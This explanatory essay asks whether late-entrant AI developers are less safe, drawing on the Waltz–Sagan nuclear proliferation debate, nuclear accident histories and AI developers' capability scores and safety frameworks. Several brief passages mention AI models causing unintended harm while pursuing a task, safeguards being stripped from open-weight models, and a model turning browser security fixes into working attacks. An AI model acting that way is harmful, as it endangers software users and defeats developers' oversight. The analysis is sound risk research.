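# Are late-entrant AI developers likely to be less safe? The evidence from nuclear proliferation

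## What counts as a late entrant, and what would make one less safe?

A late entrant is a state or company that acquires a dangerous technology after others have already built and operated it. The Soviet Union was a late entrant when it got nuclear weapons in 1949, and North Korea was a much later one in 2006. In frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), the Chinese firm DeepSeek and the French firm Mistral both started in 2023, thirteen years after the London laboratory DeepMind. Political scientists have argued since the 1980s over whether latecomers to nuclear weapons are more dangerous owners than the pioneers. Kenneth Waltz and Scott Sagan are the best-known opponents. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, Waltz expects new owners to deter threats and preserve peace, while Sagan expects them to lack adequate controls over their weapons.

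The same question now matters for AI, because the risk added by wider access depends on how safe the newcomers are, and the number of developers alone is a poor guide to it. In an invented example, one developer has a 1% chance of a serious accident each year. Adding two equally careful developers would bring the combined chance to about 3%. If the two newcomers had a 3% chance each, the total would be nearly 7%, about seven times the original risk from three times as many developers. If they had learned from the leader's mistakes and ran only half its risk, the total would be about 2%.

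*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) presents a mathematical model of AI agreements between two countries, a leader and a follower, which each advance their own frontier. Knowledge leaks from the leader and speeds up the follower, but the follower's risk depends on its own stock of safety knowledge, so its frontier is an independent source of catastrophe. In the baseline version, the dangerous period ends when either country reaches the final milestone. In another version, both countries continue until they reach it, and the follower keeps generating risk after the leader has finished. The difference in safety between the two countries is an assumption of the scenario, so evidence for or against it has to come from elsewhere. Nuclear weapons offer the longest record.

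### The order of entry

Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, count nine nuclear-armed states as of January 2026. South Africa also built a small arsenal and then dismantled it, which makes ten states that have acquired weapons of their own. Bleek (2017), in *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?*, also counts ten, and finds that 31 states at least explored the idea and 17 of them launched a programme. Squassoni (2021), in *The Next Fifty Years of Nuclear Proliferation*, recalls President Kennedy's 1963 warning that as many as 25 more states might acquire nuclear weapons within a decade. With only ten cases, it is hard to compare early and late entrants statistically.

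The programme and possession dates below come from Jo and Gartzke's (2006) *Codebook and Data Notes for "Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation"*, with one exception. North Korea had no weapons yet when they wrote, so its possession date here is the date of its first test. The test dates come from the historian Alex Wellerstein's entry *Proliferation, Nuclear* in the Encyclopedia of Military Science.

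| State | Programme began | Weapons in hand | First test |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 1945 |
| Soviet Union (now Russia) | 1943 | 1949 | 1949 |
| United Kingdom | 1941 | 1952 | 1952 |
| France | 1954 | 1960 | 1960 |
| China | 1956 | 1964 | 1964 |
| Israel | 1955 | 1966 | none acknowledged |
| South Africa | 1971 | 1979 (until 1991) | none acknowledged |
| Pakistan | 1972 | 1987 | 1998 |
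| India | 1972 (after a first attempt in 1964–65) | 1988 | 1974 |
| North Korea | 1982 | by 2006 | 2006 |

Some of these dates are judgement calls. Jo and Gartzke date Israel's entry to 1966 because it had the components ready to assemble by then, whereas the Wilson Center (2017) dates the first actual assembly to the crisis of May and June 1967. The order of India and Pakistan is harder to settle, because India exploded a device in 1974 and then held back from building an arsenal until the late 1980s. India entered 24 years before Pakistan if entry means a first test, but a year after it if entry means having weapons. Pakistan's date of 1987 rests on a strong hint from A. Q. Khan, the metallurgist behind its enrichment programme.

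The AI developers are easier to date, although some are small parts of old companies. The nine below are those that the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades on their safety practices.

| Developer | Start | What started then |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 2010 | DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014 and merged with its Google Brain team in 2023 |
| Meta | 2013 | the AI research laboratory of what was then Facebook |
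| OpenAI | 2015 | a non-profit research laboratory |
| Alibaba | 2017 | DAMO Academy, a research arm of the Chinese retail and cloud company |
| Z.ai | 2019 | Zhipu AI, a spin-off from Tsinghua University in Beijing |
| Anthropic | 2021 | a company of former OpenAI staff |
| xAI | March 2023 | Elon Musk's AI company |
| Mistral | April 2023 | a Paris company of former Google DeepMind and Meta researchers |
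| DeepSeek | July 2023 | an offshoot of the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer |

For Meta and Alibaba, the table gives the year a dedicated research arm opened, because the parent companies are much older and spent their early years on other things. A different rule would change some entry dates. For example, Alibaba's current line of models, Qwen, began in 2023, so counting from Qwen would put Alibaba's entry in the same year as DeepSeek's.

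### Late in time, behind in capability, or inexperienced

"Late" can mean that a developer started after others, that its systems are weaker than the best ones, or that its organisation has little practice at running the technology. People tend to treat these as the same thing, but each gives a different reason to worry.

Starting later can help or hurt. A newcomer can copy a proven design, read about other people's accidents and hire people who lived through them. But it may learn less from others than you would expect. Wellerstein notes that Soviet spies gave Moscow a reasonably complete picture of the Manhattan Project, the wartime American bomb programme, but that Soviet administrators distrusted the material enough to make their own scientists replicate it. This example is about building a bomb rather than handling one safely, but borrowed knowledge of any kind is useful only to people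 who can tell that it is right. Late starters may also have to work in secret. Several countries that started later hid their nuclear programmes from inspectors, and people working in secret can't easily ask outsiders for advice.

A developer that is behind in capability is less dangerous in one respect, because a weaker system can do less damage. The usual worry is about incentives, because a developer trying to catch up may skimp on safety to save time. The weaker system is reassuring only for as long as it stays weaker, which for AI isn't long. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found in May 2026 that the best downloadable models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

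A follower is also not always easy to recognise by its resources. Epoch AI gives DeepSeek-V3.2, from December 2025, a score of 146, and xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, a score of 147. It estimates that Grok 4 took more than a hundred times as much computation to train, although its figure for Grok 4 is speculative. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The estimate for DeepSeek-V3.2 is less than half of that. So a rule that uses computation as a proxy for danger can miss a follower that needs less computation to train a comparable model.

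An inexperienced organisation has no settled routine for who checks what, who may halt a launch, or how bad news reaches the top. It also lacks tacit knowledge, the know-how that people pick up by working together and can't fully write down. Sagan's worry about new nuclear states is mainly about this inexperience. Of the three, inexperience is the hardest to observe from outside, which is probably why people so often use the founding date as a stand-in for it.

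That stand-in can fail badly, as it does for Anthropic, which was the sixth of the nine to start but is not behind and was never run by novices. Its founders came from OpenAI, where Dario Amodei had led research and they had trained some of the largest language models of their day. In June 2026 the company launched Claude Fable 5, which it described as state of the art on nearly all the benchmarks it had tested, and the company is still at the front at the end of the year. Its safety record, good or bad, is therefore weak evidence about what a developer without such experienced people would do.

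Meta's laboratory opened in 2013, two years before OpenAI, but in April 2026 its model Muse Spark scored 155 on Epoch AI's index, behind OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro at 159. Mistral and xAI drew founders from leading laboratories, as Anthropic did, but neither leads today. Hiring experienced people doesn't by itself produce an experienced organisation. A researcher can know from experience when a training run is going wrong, but a new employer still has to decide who may stop the run.

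Britain was the third country to test a nuclear bomb, in 1952, but like Anthropic it had direct experience of an earlier developer's work. Its programme started in 1941, before the American one by Jo and Gartzke's dates, and British scientists then worked on the Manhattan Project. China, which entered in 1964, is a more mixed case. Soviet technicians helped until the two countries fell out, and the Chinese then carried on alone. Wellerstein calls their first device comparatively sophisticated. Sorting nuclear states into "old" and "new" by date alone puts Britain's inherited know-how and North Korea's isolation on one scale, and it's not obvious what that scale measures.

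### What safety covers

Safety here means freedom from accidents and from unauthorised use. For a nuclear weapon, an accident could be a fire that scatters plutonium or, at worst, a detonation that nobody ordered. Unauthorised use would be someone stealing the weapon, or an officer launching it without orders. For an AI system, accidents include the model causing serious harm while pursuing a task in a way its developer never intended. Unauthorised use includes outsiders stealing the model or getting past its safeguards.

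Deliberate misuse by the owner is a separate danger. A government with perfect control over its arsenal can still choose to start a nuclear war, and a company can knowingly sell its AI for a harmful purpose. Better safety engineering does little to prevent either. Much of the argument over nuclear proliferation concerns deliberate war, so evidence that new owners have been cautious about attacking each other doesn't show that their warheads are safe in storage. A launch ordered because of a false alarm is harder to classify. The order is deliberate, but the leader would not have given it without a fault in the warning system, so it makes most sense to count the launch as an accident.

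A permissive action link (PAL) is a coded lock that stops unauthorised people from arming a nuclear weapon. It guards against a thief or a rogue officer, but not against a leader who holds the code.

The nearest thing to a warhead in AI is a model's weights, the trained numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. Some developers guard their weights and sell access over the internet. Others publish them for anyone to download, run and alter, which is called an open-weight release. As an example of the stakes, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported in October 2026 that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox security fixes, which users had not yet received, into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each.

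Open weights also make safety harder to define. It is clear who has authority to use a nuclear weapon, but a developer that publishes its weights has in effect authorised everyone to use the model, and it can't recall the copies. If someone then removes the safeguards and causes harm, the developer hasn't misused the model and nobody has stolen it. It seems fairest to count this as a safety failure if the developer meant its safeguards to prevent that harm, because the question is then whether they worked.

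The main written record of what AI developers intend is their safety frameworks, which are published rules on which dangers they test for and what they do when a test reveals one. Several companies have issued them voluntarily since 2023, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and most concentrate on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyberattacks and autonomous behaviour. The frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all set capability thresholds that trigger stronger security and tighter controls on release. A framework binds, at most, the company that wrote it, and barely addresses who else gets the same capability.

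### Which pioneer to compare with

Suppose a new nuclear state, ten years after its first weapon, has no PALs (locks that prevent unauthorized use). It looks reckless compared with the United States today but normal compared with the United States in 1955, because the United States began fitting PALs only in the early 1960s, more than fifteen years after its first bomb. If the new state had copied the locks by its tenth year, it would be ahead of the United States at the same stage but could still be well behind the United States today.

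The right comparison depends on the question. Someone deciding whether one more owner is tolerable should compare the newcomer mostly with the pioneer today, because the newcomer's risk adds to the risks that already exist, even if the Americans were once as careless. Someone asking whether newcomers have a special problem, or whether everybody starts badly and improves, should compare the two at the same stage. But the pioneer had nobody to learn from, so a newcomer that only matches the pioneer's early record, with decades of other people's mistakes to study, has done rather poorly.

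Comparing countries at the same stage also requires a starting date, and the choice can change the answer. Pakistan's is 1987 if we count from when it had weapons and 1998 if we count from its first test. A raw count of accidents at the same age would also make almost any newcomer look careful, because newcomers have had less exposure, meaning less activity in which an accident could have happened. In 1966, 21 years after its first weapon, the United States had about 31,000 warheads. Pakistan reached the same age in 2008, and even in 2026 it has only about 170. At that size, Pakistan would take some 180 years to accumulate as many weapon-years as the United States did in 1966 alone.

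An AI developer's age is almost useless for judging what stage it has reached. DeepSeek turned three in the summer of 2026. When OpenAI turned three, at the end of 2018, it had not yet released GPT-2, and no language model anywhere could have helped much with a cyberattack. Matching developers by what their models can do is more informative. Z.ai's GLM-5.1, from April 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, both score about 150 on Epoch AI's index, so a fair comparison is between Z.ai in April 2026 and OpenAI eight months earlier. OpenAI already had a published safety framework by then. The Future of Life Institute, using evidence up to June 2026, found none from Z.ai. On this one measure, Z.ai trails OpenAI both today and at the same stage, though a published framework is a promise about safety, and a developer can have a good accident record without one.

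## Why did Waltz and Sagan disagree about new nuclear states?

Waltz and Sagan mostly agree on what a nuclear state has to get right. Its weapons must be able to survive an attack, and nobody may set them off by accident or without orders. They disagree about whether new nuclear states will manage this. Waltz expects every owner to be careful because no state wants to be destroyed, a view political scientists call rational deterrence theory. Sagan draws on organisation theory and focuses on the armed services, laboratories and ministries that look after the weapons, whose habits and interests may not match the state's.

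### Waltz's four premises

Waltz made his case in 1981, when by his count seven states had nuclear weapons. He thought it odd that people expected future nuclear states to do things to each other that existing ones had never done. In *Is Nuclear Zero the Best Option?*, he recalled that many people in the West had also expected disaster when Stalin's Soviet Union got the bomb.

Waltz argues that nuclear retaliation would be ruinous and that leaders know it. A small force can threaten such retaliation if some of its weapons would survive an attack, and a state with such a force has good reason to guard it well.

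Hardly anyone disputes that nuclear retaliation would be ruinous. Governments risk conventional wars because the loser usually survives, but a government facing nuclear weapons can expect to lose at least one city for every warhead that gets through. When Waltz wrote, more than a quarter of Egyptians lived in four cities, and more than a quarter of Syrians in three. Knopf (2002) notes in *Recasting the Proliferation Optimism-Pessimism Debate* that pessimists about proliferation also accept that no state will set out to fight a nuclear war.

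It is less certain that leaders always act on this knowledge. Waltz assumes only that they hate heavy losses, not that they are clever, and he supports this with leaders who might seem unlikely to show restraint. Idi Amin, Uganda's dictator, stopped taunting Britain once it looked as if British troops might come, and Muammar Gaddafi of Libya kept his 1977 clashes with Egypt limited. But leaders can understand a danger and still accept it. The National Interest's *Waltzing to Armageddon?*, a review of the debate's second edition, notes that the United States accepted a confrontation over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962 although its secretary of state, Dean Rusk, thought it could well lead to general war. Each side in a crisis knows that the other is frightened too, and can try to exploit that fear. It seems safe to assume a weaker version of the premise, that leaders avoid acts they think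 likely to bring nuclear retaliation but will run a smaller risk of it for something they want.

Waltz argues that a state needs very few nuclear weapons to deter an attack. A small nuclear state might deploy ten real weapons and ten dummies, and let its enemies think it had more. An attacker would have to be sure of destroying every real one, and soldiers can rarely promise that. In 1962 the American Tactical Air Command was certain that it could destroy 90% of the missiles in Cuba, but would not guarantee destroying the rest.

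China's early history gives some support to the idea that even a weak nuclear force can deter an attack. According to *More Will Be Worse*, Sagan's chapter in the joint book, China tested a bomb in 1964 but had no secure retaliatory force until the early 1980s. In 1969 the Soviet military practised bombing runs against mock-ups of Chinese nuclear sites, but the Soviet leadership never approved an attack. China's weak force may have deterred them, but Sagan offers another reason, that the United States had put its nuclear forces on alert. Knopf also finds a gap in the logic, because a leader who is convinced that an enemy is about to fire may strike first without expecting to destroy all of its weapons, since losing six cities is better than losing twelve.

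The premise about guarding the weapons matters most for safety, but Waltz argues for it least. He writes that new owners "have every incentive" to take good care of their weapons, because a warhead that accidentally struck another country could bring retaliation. But deterrence works on someone who is deciding whether to attack. Nobody decides to have a fire in a bomb store or a false alarm on a radar screen, so the threat of retaliation can only give the owner a reason to take precautions. That reason doesn't cover every accident, because an enemy won't retaliate for a bomb that blows up in its owner's own depot. The owner has plenty of other reasons to prevent such an explosion, but they don't depend on deterrence.

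A state may also have a reason to be careful with its weapons but lack the ability. Waltz answers that any state that can build a bomb must have skilled scientists and engineers, and that a small arsenal is easier to control than the huge American one. He adds that every nuclear country has gone through a period of having crude weapons without losing control of them. The point about small arsenals is good. The historical record is weaker evidence because it covered only seven countries, and by his own account two of them, India and Israel, might not have had any finished weapons. On coups and civil wars, he asks whom the rival factions would aim the weapons at, which is again a question about deliberate use.

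Waltz preferred nuclear weapons to spread slowly, so that states would have time to learn to live with them. This is in slight tension with his confidence in new nuclear states, since a state that needs time to learn is presumably worse at managing the weapons at first.

### Sagan's three requirements

Sagan accepts that leaders want to be careful, but asks whether the organisations under them will carry out their wishes. In *More Will Be Worse*, he argues that large organisations rely on routines because they could not coordinate thousands of people by making a fresh decision each time. They tend to take the first acceptable option instead of looking for the best one, and they keep pursuing measurable targets that no longer serve their purpose. Their units also compete with each other for money and standing. As a result, the officers in charge of a state's weapons may worry more about next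 year's budget than about safety, even if the state as a whole badly wants the weapons to be safe.

Sagan gives three requirements for stable deterrence: no state starts a preventive war, meaning an attack on a rival before it grows too strong; each side's weapons can survive a first strike; and no weapon is used by accident or without authorisation. He argues that organisations have interests that conflict with each requirement.

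Sagan argues that military officers lean towards preventive war. In his view, they are more likely than civilians to think that war will come sooner or later, their training favours attack, and they leave the politics after a war to others. In 1953 General Nathan Twining, the head of the US Air Force, urged the other service chiefs to face a decision before the Soviet Union could destroy the United States. President Eisenhower rejected such ideas and asked a group of officers what they would do with a victory that left everything from the Elbe to Vladivostok in ruins. In the early 1960s American officers also argued for striking China's nuclear sites, but civilians decided against it after Moscow refused to cooperate.

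Sagan's main example from the newer nuclear states in *The Perils of Proliferation in South Asia* (2001) is Brasstacks, an Indian exercise of 1986–87 that involved an estimated 250,000 troops and 1,500 tanks and caused a serious crisis with Pakistan. Sagan thinks that General Sundarji, the Indian army chief, meant to provoke Pakistan to get an excuse to destroy its nuclear programme, whereas the usual explanation is that Pakistan misread an ordinary exercise. Sagan relies on one of Sundarji's associates and on the memoirs of another general, P. N. Hoon, who wrote that Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi knew nothing of the plan.

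If those accounts are right, India's firm civilian control, which Sagan regards as the main protection, did not stop an army chief from trying to start a war. But it helped prevent the war, because Gandhi considered an attack in January 1987 and civilian advice against it prevailed. The record therefore fits Sagan's account of what officers want, even though the outcomes fit Waltz's prediction. A newcomer under military rule might not have civilians able to refuse. Pakistan had been under direct military rule for almost half of its existence when Sagan wrote, and a military government there started a preventive war over Kashmir in 1965, though neither side had nuclear weapons then.

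A state that might lose its nuclear weapons in an attack has reason to fire early, on a warning it hasn't had time to check. Weapons that can survive an attack are therefore safer. Sagan expects armed services, if left alone, to neglect survivability because shelters and hiding places use up money that could buy more missiles. For example, American navy leaders resisted the submarine-launched missile because they feared it would take money from their traditional programmes. It later became the hardest part of the American arsenal to destroy.

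Routines can also reveal where weapons are hidden. Soviet crews built distinctive wide curves into the roads to their missile silos, and American analysts learned to look for them. Decades later, Pakistani crews built wide-radius roads and roundabouts outside the special garages at Sargodha that held their secret missiles. Pakistan, the later entrant, repeated the Soviet mistake but did not obviously make a worse one.

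### Normal accidents and October 1962

Sagan's argument about accidents draws on Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents*, a book about nuclear power plants, petrochemical works, oil tankers and similar systems. In a complex system, the parts affect each other in ways that nobody planned and operators can't easily see, so designers can't foresee every failure. In a tightly coupled system, each step follows so quickly on the last that operators don't have time to stop a failure once it starts. Perrow calls accidents "normal" in systems with both features because a serious one will happen sooner or later, however careful the staff are. His theory doesn't say how soon, so it is hard to refute by pointing to a few decades without a serious accident.

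Members of the rival high-reliability school are more hopeful. They think an organisation can run a dangerous technology almost without accidents if it installs plenty of back-ups, learns by trial and error, and trains its people in a strong culture of reliability. Sagan has doubts about all three measures. Back-ups make a system more complex, staff who expect blame don't report their mistakes, and staff who are proud of their organisation can unite against its critics.

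The American radar station at Thule in Greenland shows how back-ups can create new dangers. The station was there to warn of Soviet missiles, but if commanders lost contact with it, they would not know whether a radio link had failed or a war had begun. So they installed alarms to detect a nuclear explosion at the site. Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers, also kept a B-52 armed with thermonuclear bombs circling overhead to check on the station. If the plane had crashed and one of its bombs had exploded, the alarms would have reported a nuclear explosion at Thule, just as they would in a real attack.

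An incident from the Cuban missile crisis shows how complexity and tight coupling can combine. Sagan writes that Vandenberg Air Force Base in California had ten silos for test missiles. When the crisis alert began, Strategic Air Command put nuclear warheads on nine of the missiles and aimed them at the communist bloc. The tenth was due for a routine test, and on 26 October officers launched it over the Pacific as planned, without checking again with Washington. The alert and the test each made sense alone, but nobody considered how they would look together. If Soviet intelligence had learned of the warheads, it might have mistaken the launch for the start of an attack. Each superpower then had about half an hour to react to a report of incoming missiles.

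Two days later, an emergency radar system that the Americans had set up to watch Cuba gave a false alarm. A technician had loaded the live system with a training tape that simulated an attack. The confused operators reported that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Tampa, Florida, and air defence headquarters learned otherwise only when no explosion followed. Again, no component had broken. The tape worked as intended, the operators reported what they saw, and the supposed missile was due to hit before anyone could work out the mistake.

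Neither incident led to anything. The Vandenberg launch was dangerous only if the Soviets knew about the warheads, saw the launch, and were ready to act on a single missile heading out over the ocean. Sagan doesn't show that the Soviets noticed it. The Tampa alarm could have started a war only if someone had ordered retaliation without waiting to see whether a warhead hit. The United States could wait and still retaliate, because one warhead on Florida would not have disarmed it. A country with a dozen weapons in places its enemy might know could feel it had to act at once. So the same mistake could be more dangerous in a new nuclear state even if it was no more likely there.

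The aftermath is more damaging to the high-reliability school. According to *More Will Be Worse*, the military did not change the relevant procedures, and it repeated accident-prone operations during another nuclear alert in 1973. At Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, officers had rigged their missiles during the 1962 crisis so that they could launch them on their own. When an investigation followed, someone altered the evidence to hide this from higher authorities, who therefore could not learn from it.

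### Why newcomers might do worse

Sagan drew much of this evidence from the United States, so it is better evidence that nuclear weapons are dangerous whoever owns them than that new owners are worse. He chose the United States because its records are fuller and because he considers it a tough test of his theory, since people widely regard its armed forces as highly professional and under strong civilian control. If even they had these problems, we should expect other countries to have more.

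This argument works fairly well for preventive war, where civilian control matters most. It is less convincing for accidents, because the United States also had thousands of weapons, many of them on alert, in one of the most complex and tightly coupled systems ever built. Perrow's theory predicts accidents in such systems, so the American case is an easy test of it.

Sagan also gives five reasons to expect more accidents from newcomers in particular.

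| Reason | How it would raise the risk | His example |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce money and organisational resources | Cruder weapons with poorer safety devices, for longer | UN inspectors found Iraq's bomb design so unstable that, one said, a rifle bullet could set it off |
| Secrecy | Little outside monitoring or public debate, and no full-scale tests to help develop safe designs | South African engineers judged that their first, untested device could not meet the safety standards they were drawing up |
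| Short warning times | Neighbours have only minutes to judge whether an alarm is real | India and Pakistan share a border, whereas the superpowers at first had many hours |
| Delegated authority to fire | Officers in the field may mistake something else for an attack | Saddam Hussein told officers to fire chemical and biological warheads at Israel if they believed that Baghdad had suffered a nuclear attack |
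| Domestic unrest | Fighting near weapons, sabotage, hasty transport and rushed tests | In 1966, during the Cultural Revolution, a Chinese marshal had a missile with a live nuclear warhead fired 800 kilometres across China |

The reasons are plausible, but some of the examples are weak evidence. Iraq never finished a bomb, and Saddam Hussein's orders covered other weapons. The South African engineers found the faults in their device themselves, as a careful organisation would. The Chinese test is much better evidence, because the warhead was real, China had had the bomb for only two years, and the marshal apparently knew the risk and took it for political reasons.

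Sagan also cites a false alarm in Pakistan. Just before the country's nuclear tests in May 1998, senior intelligence officers told the prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, that Indian and Israeli aircraft were about to strike the test site. The officers may have misidentified a plane, which would fit Perrow's account of accidents. Or they may have invented the threat to push a wavering prime minister into testing, which would fit Sagan's account of organisations that pursue their own interests.

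Only one of the five reasons, secrecy, has much to do with lateness itself. States that started their weapons programmes after others had begun to oppose proliferation had good reason to hide them. Poverty, a hostile neighbour, fear of a strike on the capital and domestic unrest could affect a nuclear state no matter when it got its weapons. One of Sagan's examples of unrest is the Soviet Union, which hurriedly moved warheads out of unstable regions in 1991, 42 years after its first test. A late entrant that was rich, stable and far from its enemies would avoid most of these problems.

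Sagan also concedes that small arsenals can be safer in some ways. He describes those of India and Pakistan as smaller and less complex than the superpowers' were, though more tightly coupled because the two countries are so close. In peacetime India, and most likely Pakistan, did not keep warheads mounted on missiles in the field, which leaves more time to catch an error. Sagan wanted the United States and Russia to move towards this arrangement. But it may not last through a crisis, when both India and Pakistan might start assembling weapons in a hurry. Both also seemed to be planning to use their missile test sites for real launches in wartime, and the same overlap between testing and war use made the Vandenberg launch dangerous.

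The National Interest's reviewer concluded that if the danger lies in bad management, Sagan should not object to new owners who manage their weapons well. His pessimism would then be about certain kinds of organisation, many of which happen to be in new nuclear states. Sagan admitted that none of those states had yet had a catastrophic weapons accident, but he called their good record the lull before the storm.

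### Two readings of the Kargil war

India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998 and were at war in Kashmir within a year, as Yusuf notes in *Brokering Peace in Nuclear Environments*. In May 1999 Indian intelligence discovered what looked like regular Pakistani troops in mountain positions near Kargil, on India's side of the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir. Indian soldiers and jets attacked the positions for almost two months, and more than 1,000 people died. The Indian forces stayed on their own side of the line, but India's prime minister, Atal Vajpayee, told the United States that he might have to order attacks into Pakistan. In July Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, flew to Washington and promised to withdraw.

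Devin Hagerty, a scholar on Waltz's side of the debate, wrote in 1998 that it was an ironclad law that nuclear states do not fight wars with one another. Knopf observes that the Kargil war contradicted this within a year, by political scientists' standard threshold of 1,000 deaths. Soviet and Chinese troops had also clashed in 1969, when both countries had nuclear weapons, so this kind of fighting wasn't unique to the newest nuclear states.

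Optimists could still reply that the Kargil war stayed small. In *Restraining Kargil*, Gerchicoff (2013) argues that nuclear deterrence is the most compelling explanation of why it never became a full-scale war. According to Knopf, Waltz accepted in the revised edition of the debate that nuclear states may fight limited wars, but argued that the risk of nuclear war would keep them limited.

Sagan was more interested in how the war began. In *Sagan Responds*, part of a later magazine exchange with Waltz, he wrote that it happened because Pakistan had the bomb. Its generals thought the new arsenal protected them enough to secretly send soldiers into Indian-held Kashmir. Strategists use the term "stability-instability paradox" for the idea that two rivals feel freer to start a small war when they feel safer from an all-out one.

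Sagan also saw the habits of a military organisation in how the Pakistani army planned its surprise in the mountains. The army prepared carefully but gave little thought to how India or the rest of the world would react, and it may never have fully briefed Sharif. Afterwards, each country concluded that the other would back down if shown enough resolve, which is worrying when both believe it.

Both readings could be right, since confidence in nuclear weapons may have helped to start the fighting and fear of nuclear war may have kept it limited. Neither has much bearing on accidents, because the operation was deliberate. The most important detail for safety is a claim by India's army chief that Pakistan had begun to ready nuclear forces at some of its missile launch areas. If he was right, Pakistan was giving up the protection of keeping its warheads unassembled only a year after its first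 nuclear test, during a war and with only minutes to judge any alarm.

### The cost of rare errors

Knopf thinks Waltz's side was winning the argument by the usual standards of social science. There had been no nuclear war, and crises between new nuclear states had mostly ended as rational deterrence theory predicts. But a theory can be right nearly every time and still be the wrong basis for policy if its rare errors are catastrophic. Knopf quotes the political scientist Peter Feaver, who said a theory that correctly predicted peace 99.5% of the time would belong in the social science hall of fame. The other 0.5% would still matter enormously. The Arms Control Wonk blog post *Kenneth Waltz* (2009) called the debate an unfair fight because Waltz has to be right every time, while Sagan needs to be right only once.

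The record so far can't settle the disagreement, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose each crisis between nuclear states had a 0.5% chance of ending in nuclear use. The chance of getting through 50 crises safely would be 0.995<sup>50</sup>, or about 78%, so a clean record would be likely despite the danger. The chance of at least one nuclear use would reach 50% only after about 140 crises. If the risk were 0.1% per crisis, the chance of getting through 50 safely would be 95%. New nuclear states could therefore be five times as dangerous as the pioneers, and 50 peaceful endings would barely help us detect the difference.

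Knopf also argues that both theories can be partly right. Most states may behave sensibly most of the time, as Waltz expects, while the organisational failures that Sagan describes account for the exceptions. Those exceptions aren't a complete case against the spread of nuclear weapons, because deterrence may prevent some conventional wars, which also kill people. Knopf concludes that governments have to weigh some risk of nuclear war against having fewer conventional wars. They can't decide how much of that risk to take just by knowing which theory is usually right.

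## Did newer nuclear states have more weapons accidents?

The United States has acknowledged 32 serious accidents with its nuclear weapons. India, Pakistan and North Korea, the three newest nuclear states, have acknowledged none, and outsiders know of none that involved a nuclear warhead. At first sight, this is the opposite of what Sagan's side of the debate expects. *The Fragile Balance of Terror* (Narang and Sagan, 2022) still argues that adding nuclear states with few resources and immature organisations makes nuclear use more likely. The accident counts are hard to compare, because the United States had nearly a hundred times as many warheads at its peak as India and Pakistan together have now, kept some of its warheads in the air around the clock, and eventually published a list of its accidents.

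### The American list

The Defense Department compiled its list after a missile exploded in Arkansas in September 1980, according to Unredacted's *Narrative Summaries of Accidents Involving Nuclear Weapons* (2013). The Center for Defense Information's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Accidents* (1981) reprints the list with comments. The department counted any unexpected event that caused a nuclear weapon or component to burn, explode conventionally, or be lost or stolen, and any that caused radioactive contamination or endangered the public. It also counted the accidental launch of a nuclear-capable weapon system if the launch could create a risk of war.

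None of the 32 accidents caused a nuclear explosion, even a partial one. But nuclear bombs contain conventional explosives that set off the nuclear reaction, and in at least ten of the accidents some of these explosives blew up. Nineteen of the accidents happened in the 1950s and only one after 1968.

On 24 January 1961 the right wing of a B-52 bomber failed over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two nuclear bombs fell out as the plane broke up. One came down by parachute. The other hit waterlogged farmland so hard that the Air Force could not recover a part containing uranium, even after digging down 50 feet. Daniel Ellsberg, a former defence analyst, said that five of the six safety devices on the intact bomb had failed. The official summary does not mention this.

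In January 1966 a B-52 collided with its refuelling plane over the Spanish village of Palomares. The conventional explosives in two of its four bombs went off on impact and scattered plutonium over the fields. A third bomb fell into the sea, and the US Navy took about eighty days to recover it. Two years later, a fire brought down another B-52 near Thule in Greenland, and all four of its bombs burned on the sea ice. In Sagan's scenario for the Thule radar station, an armed bomber crashes nearby and a nuclear explosion sets off the alarms, but this crash caused no nuclear explosion.

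The last accident on the list happened near Damascus, Arkansas, in September 1980. A repairman dropped a heavy wrench socket into the silo of a Titan II missile, and it punctured a fuel tank. About eight and a half hours later the fuel vapour exploded, killing one man and throwing the warhead 600 feet, but the warhead stayed intact.

The Soviet Union never published a comparable list. Its best-known accidents are submarine losses, which are hard to hide from a rival that is listening for submarines. K-129 sank in the Pacific in 1968 with three nuclear missiles, K-219 in the Atlantic in 1986 with more than a dozen, and the *Komsomolets* in the Norwegian Sea in 1989 with two nuclear torpedoes. Britain, which never had more than a few hundred warheads, has acknowledged about twenty mostly minor mishaps that occurred between 1960 and 1991. In one, a lorry carrying nuclear bombs slid off an icy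 road in Wiltshire. The first three nuclear states all had accidents, but only the American record is complete enough to calculate a rate.

### India's accidental missile launch

The best-documented accident in a newer nuclear state involved an unarmed missile. On 9 March 2022, the Indian air force accidentally fired a BrahMos supersonic cruise missile. War on the Rocks' *The Curious Case of the Accidental Indian Missile Launch* reports that it flew south-west over India, turned towards Pakistan and crashed near the city of Mian Channu in less than seven minutes. DW's *India fires officers for Pakistan missile mishap* reports that it landed about 125 kilometres inside Pakistan and damaged a wall but hurt nobody.

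India first blamed a technical malfunction during routine maintenance, but the air force's inquiry later blamed three officers who had not followed standard procedure. Samaa TV's *IAF admits this failure behind accidental BrahMos missile firing into Pakistan*, citing the Indian broadcaster NDTV, reports the details from a reply to the Delhi High Court. The commander of a convoy carrying the missiles had not made sure that their combat connectors were unplugged before the convoy was due to move as part of an inspection. The connectors were still attached to a junction box, which led to the firing.

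The mistake was a single forgotten step, which should not be enough to send a missile into another country. Christopher Clary notes in the War on the Rocks article that missiles usually have several physical safeguards during maintenance. When an American Pershing II misfired in Germany in 1985, it stayed clamped to its launcher.

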